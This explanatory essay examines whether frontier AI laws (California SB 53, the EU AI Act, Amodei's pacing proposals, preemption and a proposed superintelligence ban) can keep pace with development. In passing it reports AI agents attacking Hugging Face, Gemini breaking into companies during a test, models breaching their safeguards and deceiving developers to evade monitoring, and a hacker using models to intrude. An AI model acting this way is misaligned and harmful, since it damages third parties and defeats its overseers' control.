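# Can AI law keep pace with the frontier race, and whom can it not reach?

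## What AI laws try to control, and what keeping pace would mean

AI laws place duties on the people and companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Some cover particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Others cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies build these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and several Chinese developers are some months behind. The European Union and a few American states, including California, have passed laws aimed at frontier models. The US Congress is considering several bills but has passed none.

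Whether such laws can keep pace with the companies depends on what "keeping pace" means, and people who argue about it often mean different things. It also depends on who has to obey them. A statute that binds Google may do nothing about an extortion gang that has downloaded somebody else's model.

### How a law picks out a frontier model

A legislature that wants to regulate only the most capable models needs a way to identify them early, ideally before anyone has built them. California and the European Union both count the computation used in training. To train a model, a developer runs data through it and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer can count the arithmetic operations this takes (FLOP, short for floating-point operations). A compute threshold is the number of operations above which legal duties apply.

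California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can designate other models on different evidence. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take nearly four months to reach California's threshold. Few organisations can pay for that. California's legislators intended this, and wrote in the bill that they hoped to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

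Computation also appeals to lawmakers because training on this scale takes a great deal of planning. The European Act therefore treats developers as able to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. But computation is only a proxy for capability. Developers can now improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training count, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may weaken training thresholds. European legislators expected problems of this kind, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* describes the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with tests of capability. The Commission can adjust the threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only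 send recommendations to the legislature.

### Why the builders speak of a race

Part of the race is commercial. A company that spends an extra three months on safety tests gives its rivals three months to win its customers. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and so make the dangers of AI more acute. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race.

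The rest is rivalry between states. Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejected a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". President Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. The gap between the leading countries is small enough to make the worry plausible. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and thirteen to fourteen if its developers could not follow American work so closely. One way to follow is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities.

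Recursive self-improvement is the repeated use of AI systems to build more capable successors. In September, Amodei wrote that it had begun across the industry. If he is right, a lead of a few months could become much more valuable than it is today, which gives every competitor a reason to get ahead.

Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company makes careful practices attractive and others copy them. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races for capability in order to lead on safety induces everyone else to race too. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead also accelerates the field.

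Several AI companies now ask for limits on themselves, which is unusual. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report reposted by Ya Libnan, describes appeals from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on 30 November 2026, and quotes Anthropic's Amodei as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A company that slows down alone falls behind competitors that don't, while a law could slow all of them together. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules whose fixed costs large companies can absorb and small ones cannot. Both readings may be true, since a rule can benefit established companies and still reduce a danger.

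### Three meanings of keeping pace

Keeping pace may mean that legislators write a rule before the harm it addresses occurs, with definitions that still fit the technology when the rule takes effect. SB 53 does fairly well on this test. The incidents it requires developers to report include loss of control over a model and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Legislators settled that list the year before a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, the incident that alarmed Amodei. But legislators can foresee the right kind of event and still set the wrong threshold for it. Loss of control counts under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury, and Amodei notes that nobody was hurt in the attack.

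Keeping pace may mean enforcing rules in time. An official has to learn what a company is doing, decide whether it is lawful and act before the next model makes the decision moot. Officials can do this without an AI statute. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes, to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The department acted quickly, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart count such improvisation as "regulatory debt" because each reuse of an old law for a new purpose makes the whole system harder to run. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find regulation by presidential action less transparent, accountable and stable than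 regulation by statute.

The most demanding meaning of keeping pace is that rules slow development itself, which is what "pacing the frontier" usually refers to. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. SB 53 does not slow development, since a company can comply with every clause and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. The bill does not fail by its own standard, because its stated aim is transparency.

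ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on what companies may use to build models, such as chips or automated research, from a requirement to hold finished models back for testing. Holding a model back protects the public for a while, but the company can keep increasing its capabilities internally. Development can also slow without a law. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic voluntarily postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

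### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars call the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on methods for analysing AI policy, cites Gary Marchant and colleagues (2011) and Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) for the idea and stresses that the cause is structural. The lag does harm because old rules stay in force after the technology they describe has changed, and because new problems appear that no rule covers. The mismatch is wide with AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

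Legislating earlier is difficult for a reason the historian of science David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social consequences well enough to regulate them. By the time the consequences are plain, businesses and daily habits depend on the technology, and "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted from the book by the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). The car is the standard example. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee its effect on city air. Some decades later the effect was plain, but the design had become hard to change.

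Collingridge thought control could still succeed despite the dilemma, and he favoured arrangements that adapt as evidence comes in, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. Regulation has also worked better in practice than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that rules often lag and then catch up. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and later cleaned them up. Nuclear power and civil aviation, which seemed the hard cases in the 1970s, built up good safety records, partly because a limited number of competent organisations ran them and engineers could build in many layers of protection.

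It is uncertain how reassuring this is about AI. As with nuclear power, a few large organisations do frontier training in a few large facilities, which should make it easier to regulate. But the same article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the risks that regulators have handled badly, which fairly describes a general-purpose model once many people can use it. The article also counts a pattern of lagging and catching up as a success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible, a condition that matters more for AI than it did for cars. Late rules may be tolerable to someone who fears fraud or unfair hiring software, but they may be worthless to someone who fears that recursive self-improvement will take AI beyond human control.

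In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a structured survey of experts on the future of European AI governance, 81 per cent thought it likely or very likely that AI would outstrip governments' capacity to regulate within ten years. One respondent disagreed, calling the lag "an old argument and not universally true". The panel's forecasts are better evidence of expert mood than of what will happen.

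The dilemma has already shaped what companies ask for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei says that Anthropic supported transparency laws at first because detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real risks. Regulators would learn from what developers disclosed, and binding rules would follow once the dangers were clear. He now thinks they are clear, and he worries that governments' first moves are "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

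### The points at which law can act

A law can regulate a frontier model at any of several stages before the model can hurt anyone. The earliest is the supply of chips. Training requires many advanced chips, and few companies make them. Those companies are a chokepoint, meaning a supplier or intermediary that many actors depend on and that the law can reach. American export controls use this chokepoint to restrict which chips Chinese developers can buy.

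Amodei's November proposals, as summarized by La Nación, would regulate training. They would let a regulator block the training of models above certain capability levels if their safeguards did not match, and would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor.

After training a model, a company may use it internally for months before any customer sees it, and recursive self-improvement would take place at this stage. SB 53 regulates this stage only lightly. It requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

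Most existing duties apply when a company releases a model. The European Act covers models that a company places on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models still used only for research, development or prototyping. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer makes a new frontier model available to others. How a company releases a model matters as much as when. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can watch for abuse and cut customers off. If it publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the resulting open-weight model, and the company cannot recall it. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and a comparable one appearing in an open-weight model. It therefore limits how long control at the point of release can last.

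A law can also regulate customers. The European Act sets duties for businesses that deploy high-risk systems. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies using frontier models to limit what the systems may do and to make sure they can switch off autonomous functions. Finally, a law can address harm itself. Prosecutors can charge extortion without an AI statute, and SB 53 requires developers to report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

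A rule at any of these points may be legally binding or voluntary. The accord that technology executives signed with Trump in September 2026, which calls for internal and external auditors, is voluntary, WPXI reports. SB 53 mixes the two. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the law then requires the company to follow it, with civil penalties if it does not. Congress could displace state laws like this one with a federal law, which is called preemption. Under "floor" preemption, stricter state laws would survive.

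### Whom the law can reach

Companies within a regulator's reach have offices, staff, bank accounts and customers in its territory. It can fine them, and they usually have too much to lose to ignore it. Companies abroad are harder to control. A Chinese developer that sells in Europe has to meet European rules there, but one that stays out of the European market has little to fear from EU regulators. Foreign governments can press it only indirectly, for instance by restricting its supply of chips.

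Criminal and terrorist groups are non-state actors, meaning they act without a government's authority. They will not publish safety frameworks, so authorities have to catch them or work through the businesses they depend on. No court can compel governments that refuse the rules, so other states can only threaten or bargain with them. Any bargain needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply, and Amodei's September essay treats this as a serious obstacle to any agreement with authoritarian governments. Even governments that make the rules tend to exempt some government activity. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

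A model can also pass from one of these groups to another, and legislators write the duties in a way that does not carry them over to the new holder. In AGORA's text of SB 53, a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who has used or intends to use the threshold amount of computing power for it. Someone who downloads or steals the finished weights has not trained the model, and someone who then fine-tunes the copy on a few rented chips uses only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. The original training run counts towards whether the model is a frontier model, so a lawyer might dispute this reading, but the duties seem to fall on whoever paid for the computation. Ordinary criminal law still applies to the person with the copy, but police can act only once that person attempts or commits a crime, and only if they can find them. California's legislators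 knew that they had left a gap, and wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

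## Four views on what national law can do about the race

Hardly anyone in the American debate wants to leave the law as it is. Some people want Congress to create rules that a regulator can tighten as models improve. The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want to replace a growing number of state laws with one light national standard. Some security specialists expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever legislators do, and would focus on defences instead. Two progressive members of Congress want to forbid the most dangerous development. Nearly all of them would gain money, influence or votes if their view prevailed, so their interests do little to show who is right.

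### Rules that tighten as models improve

Dario Amodei's case for regulation starts from the claim that AI has no fixed probability of ending in disaster. In his November essay, he argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a law that requires careful work reduces the danger without halting development.

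Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has asked for more regulation over time. In June 2025 he wanted a federal transparency standard requiring developers to publish how they test their models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later he asked for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 he published an outline of a five-part law that would apply only to frontier companies.

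The outline would regulate models much earlier in their life, requiring a company to assess a new frontier model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), monitoring and security each time it began to train the model or use it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's training, internal use or release after following a set administrative procedure. Companies would disclose serious incidents publicly but could reserve sensitive material for regulators and evaluators, according to the list in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column.

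Every frontier company would also have to admit evaluators and give them roughly the access an employee has. These evaluators could work for the government or for a private organisation it licenses. Amodei models this on bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks.

Of the proposals, Amodei's speed limit bears most directly on the race. He would let companies use AI to help with development, but he wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human participation. A significantly more capable model could not be used to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, probably with exceptions for safety and security work, and an agency could extend the wait. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the limit to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction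 in a nuclear reactor from running away. Even if training took no time, waits of 60 to 90 days would limit the cycle to four to six rounds a year.

Amodei calls the remaining proposal pacing. An agency would set capability levels and the safety and security measures required at each. It would block the training or deployment of any model that passed a level without those measures, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He suggests the agency might be CAISSI, the AI safety body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and he proposes no figures for the levels.

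Such a law could keep pace because it would leave the numerical limits to an agency. Congress would decide who sets them and by what procedure, and the agency could change them as models changed, which California's officials cannot do under SB 53. Amodei would also let states pass stricter safety laws, and a company that complied with the federal rules could still be sued if it failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz quotes these passages with approval.

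But a flexible law depends heavily on the regulator's judgement and power to act. When Amodei first proposed embedded evaluators, in September, the bank-regulation scholar Julie Andersen Hill told CNBC that the comparison with banks failed. She said bank examiners can order a bank to drop a line of business, limit its growth, change its managers or, in extreme cases, close, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report (relayed by 凤凰网, *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”*, 2026). His November outline largely answers this objection by giving the government the power to block. Her other warnings still apply. She said bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and have been criticised for growing too close to the banks, and that constant supervision costs small firms proportionately more than large ones.

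Testing can miss serious risks because they may appear only under a combination of conditions that no evaluator tried, says Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Access to evidence can also be limited. According to a TechCrunch report that Diario TI summarizes, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's progress in capabilities had nearly doubled in a year, mostly because the company used its own AI, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic itself wrote a safety framework for SB 53 while keeping a separate policy.

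Amodei has a lot of money at stake. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, the largest initial share offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, though one day's trading is poor evidence of a motive.

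Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence. In October a draft bill that the company had shared privately with lawmakers reached the press. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that the bill would have displaced state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who checked their models. In his essay six weeks later, Amodei took nearly the opposite position on both blocking models and state law.

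Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft after safety advocates protested. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that offering such a text as a starting point was itself a bad sign. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, has suggested that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

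### A private regulator or a new agency

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, would give much of the work to the industry. In the summer of 2026 he proposed a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all praised the idea. It might help law keep pace, because the people who understand the models would write the detailed standards and could revise them without waiting for Congress. Government agencies may lack the staff to do this themselves. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects them to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems.

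Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces securities laws that Congress built up over nearly a century, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its work. Federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy closely to that supervision. AI has no comparable body of law or agency. The advocacy group Better Markets goes further, finding little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under the commission's supervision.

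The new body would regulate the same companies that praised the plan, and they would presumably have a large say in its standards. OpenAI has since proposed even less government involvement. Diario TI reports that hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limiting superintelligence through standards agreed between companies, with no specific role for the state. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that the idea of any national AI regulator was flawed.

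Private testing can also fail when companies pay their own testers. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky mortgage bonds received top grades. He would rather copy Underwriters Laboratories, which tests how products fail against independent standards. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that two states are introducing forms of outside review. A coming Illinois law will require frontier developers to bring in outside auditors, and California is about to start approving and supervising organisations that verify AI risks.

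Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition, protect personal data and prepare for future technologies. They base their argument on what happened when Congress legislated one problem at a time. In 1973 a government advisory committee recommended a general code for the use of personal records. The following year Congress applied it to federal agencies but not to private businesses. In 1988 it protected video rental records, after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee, but the law covers little else. When the internet brought commercial surveillance on a huge scale, no general privacy law was in place to deal with it. They fear that a statute on frontier models alone would become outdated in the same way.

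An agency with general powers could respond to a new kind of model without a new act of Congress. But creating one is slow, and a mandate that also covers competition and privacy would give more companies a reason to fight it. Ramzanali and Lenhart concede that rules for a few frontier companies "may be necessary today". Their political aim is wider than AI safety, since they want to regulate markets they think the federal government should have regulated decades ago.

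### The cost of binding rules

President Trump has argued for milder regulation on the grounds that China could catch up, and has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The argument has some force if a small lead in AI is as valuable as many people in the industry believe, because Congress can add a missing rule later, while a country that falls behind might never catch up.

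The administration has acted on this view. In December 2025 an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House released a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes both steps.

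Where the administration does want safeguards on the frontier companies, it has mostly asked for promises. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Because the accord is voluntary, companies can start at once and change arrangements that work badly, but a company under commercial pressure also has a reason to break its commitments. Anthropic signed the accord and Amodei has welcomed it, but he argues that a single company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public, InfoCom reports.

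The administration is willing to impose some controls on AI. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June was far more drastic than anything in SB 53. The administration seems to prefer controls that it can impose and lift at its own discretion, an approach that is flexible but gives companies little idea of what to expect.

Industry groups complain mainly about state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from economic growth as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and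 productivity.

Companies that must follow dozens of conflicting statutes have a real grievance. But CCIA's count covers AI bills in general, and few states have laws aimed at frontier developers. The figures support uniform rules on everyday uses of AI better than they support weak rules on the most capable models. The industry has not yet persuaded legislators. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act is the House bill closest to what the industry wants, and its sponsors are rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

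Ben Lorica, who writes about the AI industry, objects instead that nobody has defined what some of the proposed laws would forbid. He asks whether it counts as recursive self-improvement when a coding agent improves the software that trains the next model, or when an agent runs experiments and selects the best results. He doubts that a ban would mean much until somebody can answer. A definition written now might also catch harmless engineering and miss the dangerous kind. Lorica says he thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would normally rely on existing laws for each industry, but he supports security requirements for training, reporting of serious incidents, and short delays to finish safety tests.

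Amodei's waiting period avoids part of this difficulty. It would restrict what a company does with a particular model for a fixed time, so officials would not have to decide whether a whole research programme amounted to recursive self-improvement. They would still have to decide when a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one. Companies might also stay below that threshold by releasing many small improvements. OpenAI proposes a measure based on perplexity (roughly, how badly a model predicts text), which Amodei has welcomed as a step towards a common scale of capability.

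To keep the United States from losing its lead, Amodei would slow China as well. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, protect model weights and crack down on distillation. Three bills before Congress would strengthen the controls on chips and equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Amodei estimates that American laboratories are at times 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which he thinks is enough to allow some caution.

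HotAir replies that Amodei's rules would bind only American companies, that no Chinese company would admit Western auditors, and that Nvidia's hold on advanced computing is weakening. This objection has some weight. A single 90-day wait is short compared with a lead of 6 to 12 months, but the waits would recur with every generation of models. Four waits would add up to about a year if each delayed American progress by the full 90 days and didn't delay Chinese progress at all. Neither assumption is likely to hold, since people could keep working during the wait and Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models. Still, Amodei's plan for domestic regulation depends heavily on export controls that others must enforce.

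### Defences in place of restrictions

All of these proposals assume that control over frontier developers is worth having. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026), who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He was responding to a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyberattacks.

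His main evidence is how quickly open-weight models follow closed ones. Independent evaluators compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both released within about the previous two months. Kimi performed competitively on structured cybersecurity tasks but was weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so its lag in these more dangerous skills was longer than the gap between release dates.

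Uren also describes a case in which the models' safeguards achieved little. OALABS Research obtained the working files of a hacker of modest ability who had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten violations of their usage policies. Uren argues that a criminal's request can look exactly like a legitimate security tester's, differing only in intention, but he does not conclude that safeguards are useless. A law that required stricter refusals would therefore hinder defenders too. He believes that the same hacker could now get similar help from an open-weight model running on his own machine.

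Uren therefore argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He says they should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing public and private systems. This would build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harmful uses of AI and recover from them. OpenAI is already running a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to make open-source software more secure, and in June a Canadian court allowed the country's main intelligence service to remove malicious software from servers and home routers. Law has a role here too, because somebody must authorise such operations and decide who pays for better security.

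A great advantage of resilience is that it does not depend on who the attacker is. A repaired server resists a criminal gang, a hostile government or a runaway AI agent. Several of the year's accidents support Uren. KTVU reports that when Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test, it guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Ordinary good practice would probably have prevented all three break-ins. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, used a previously unknown vulnerability as well as stolen credentials.

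Resilience looks much less promising outside computing. Engineers can send a software fix to millions of machines, but there is no equivalent for a new pathogen. Uren's evidence concerns cybersecurity, while Amodei's proposed tests also cover biology and loss of control.

Restrictions can also give defences time to improve. Anthropic has postponed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse are better, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Even a few months' delay would let defenders use a powerful model before attackers have one. Uren admits that improving security across government and industry will be "a heavy lift", which makes the extra months more useful than he allows.

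His readers include people in the security industry, which stands to gain if governments buy defences, and his newsletter carries sponsored interviews. That financial interest resembles Amodei's, on a smaller scale.

### Forbidding the most dangerous development

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, after several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke through their developers' safeguards. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Sanders compares the race to driving towards a cliff, where a sensible driver would brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

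The best argument for a pause comes from critics of Amodei's plan. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. An agency would be guessing when it approved a model, and its approval would reassure the public and let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, considers Amodei's waiting periods too short and says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Under a pause, companies would have to wait for adequate rules, whereas most current law lets them proceed until a regulator finds a reason to stop them.

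Amodei replies that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

The reasons are not equally good. The danger from authoritarian states is a reason to oppose an American pause that China does not join, but not a pause that binds everyone. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant countries. The benefits are real, but a pause would delay many of them without necessarily destroying them, though people who die of a curable disease in the meantime would lose everything. The argument depends mostly on the belief that companies can build such systems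 safely, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes this or how he would find out if it were false.

The bill's permanent ban would be hard to enforce because officials would have to know before a training run that it would produce a superintelligent model. Westover and Sheffield think nobody can make that kind of prediction. Lorica's demand for a definition applies even more strongly to this ban than to one on recursive self-improvement. In practice, most of the bill's effect would probably come from the temporary pause, because officials could enforce it with a cruder measure such as the amount of computation. That would stop some harmless projects, but supporters of the bill would presumably accept that.

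Sanders and Casar have political reasons to take a firm position. Several incidents this year frightened the public, and Lorica would not be surprised if some proposals to regulate frontier laboratories became litmus tests in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary. A politician can gain from supporting a popular ban even if it has little chance of passing. But unlike Amodei, Sanders and Casar don't own shares in the companies they want to restrain.

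### Where the disagreement is about facts

Evidence can't settle the parts of this disagreement that are about values, such as how much risk a cure for a major disease would justify, but other parts can be investigated.

The speed of lawmaking matters most to the plans of Amodei, Ramzanali and Lenhart, which need an agency that can revise its requirements in the few months between one leading model and the next. If agencies take years to change a rule even when Congress has given them the power, flexible regulation loses much of its advantage over a voluntary accord or a simple ban.

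They also need an agency that can enforce its decisions. A regulator with the power to block a model is of little use if companies control what information it sees, or if its officials hesitate to stop a product worth billions of dollars. Existing European and Californian rules should give some early indication of whether regulators can do this, although the powers they grant differ from those Amodei wants.

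Trump and Amodei both expect binding rules to slow American companies, but they disagree about whether the slowdown is a drawback or the purpose of the rules. Yoon expects Amodei's rules to slow the companies too little. All three could be wrong about the size of the effect. For example, a company might use a compulsory wait to prepare its next training run and lose hardly any time.

Uren's position depends on how quickly others can copy closed models. It is stronger if open-weight models keep following closed ones within months, particularly at finding vulnerabilities, and weaker if distillation gets harder and the lag grows. The lag also matters for Amodei's and Sanders's positions, because limits on a few American companies protect people only until someone else can offer the same capabilities.

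Everyone who wants to slow the race has to make an assumption about China. Amodei assumes that export controls can preserve the American lead while he seeks cooperation on safety, and critics such as HotAir assume that China will not slow down. If China would accept limits that outsiders could check, Amodei's first objection to a pause and Trump's argument for milder rules would both be much weaker.

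## How fast laws are made compared with how fast models change

Congress would have to pass a flexible law like Amodei's before any agency could start revising it. Governments abroad and a few American states have already turned AI proposals into enforceable rules, which took them from four months to more than five years.

### From proposal to force

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Proposal to force |
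|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | 19 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 8 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | about 22 months |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 39 months |
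| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | vetoed 29 September 2024 | never | none |

The table makes the AI Act look faster than it was, because the duties on developers of general-purpose models did not apply when the Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the first of these duties a year later, in August 2025, and the start of enforcement a year after that, on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission could not demand documents from a developer or fine it until enforcement started. That was five years and three months after the Act was proposed.

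Much of this time had little to do with frontier models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Parliament and the member states agreed on it in December 2023. The EU settled its frontier rules in about a year, then took more than two and a half years to make them enforceable. Some of the wait was deliberate, since companies needed time to prepare and the Commission had to staff a new AI Office.

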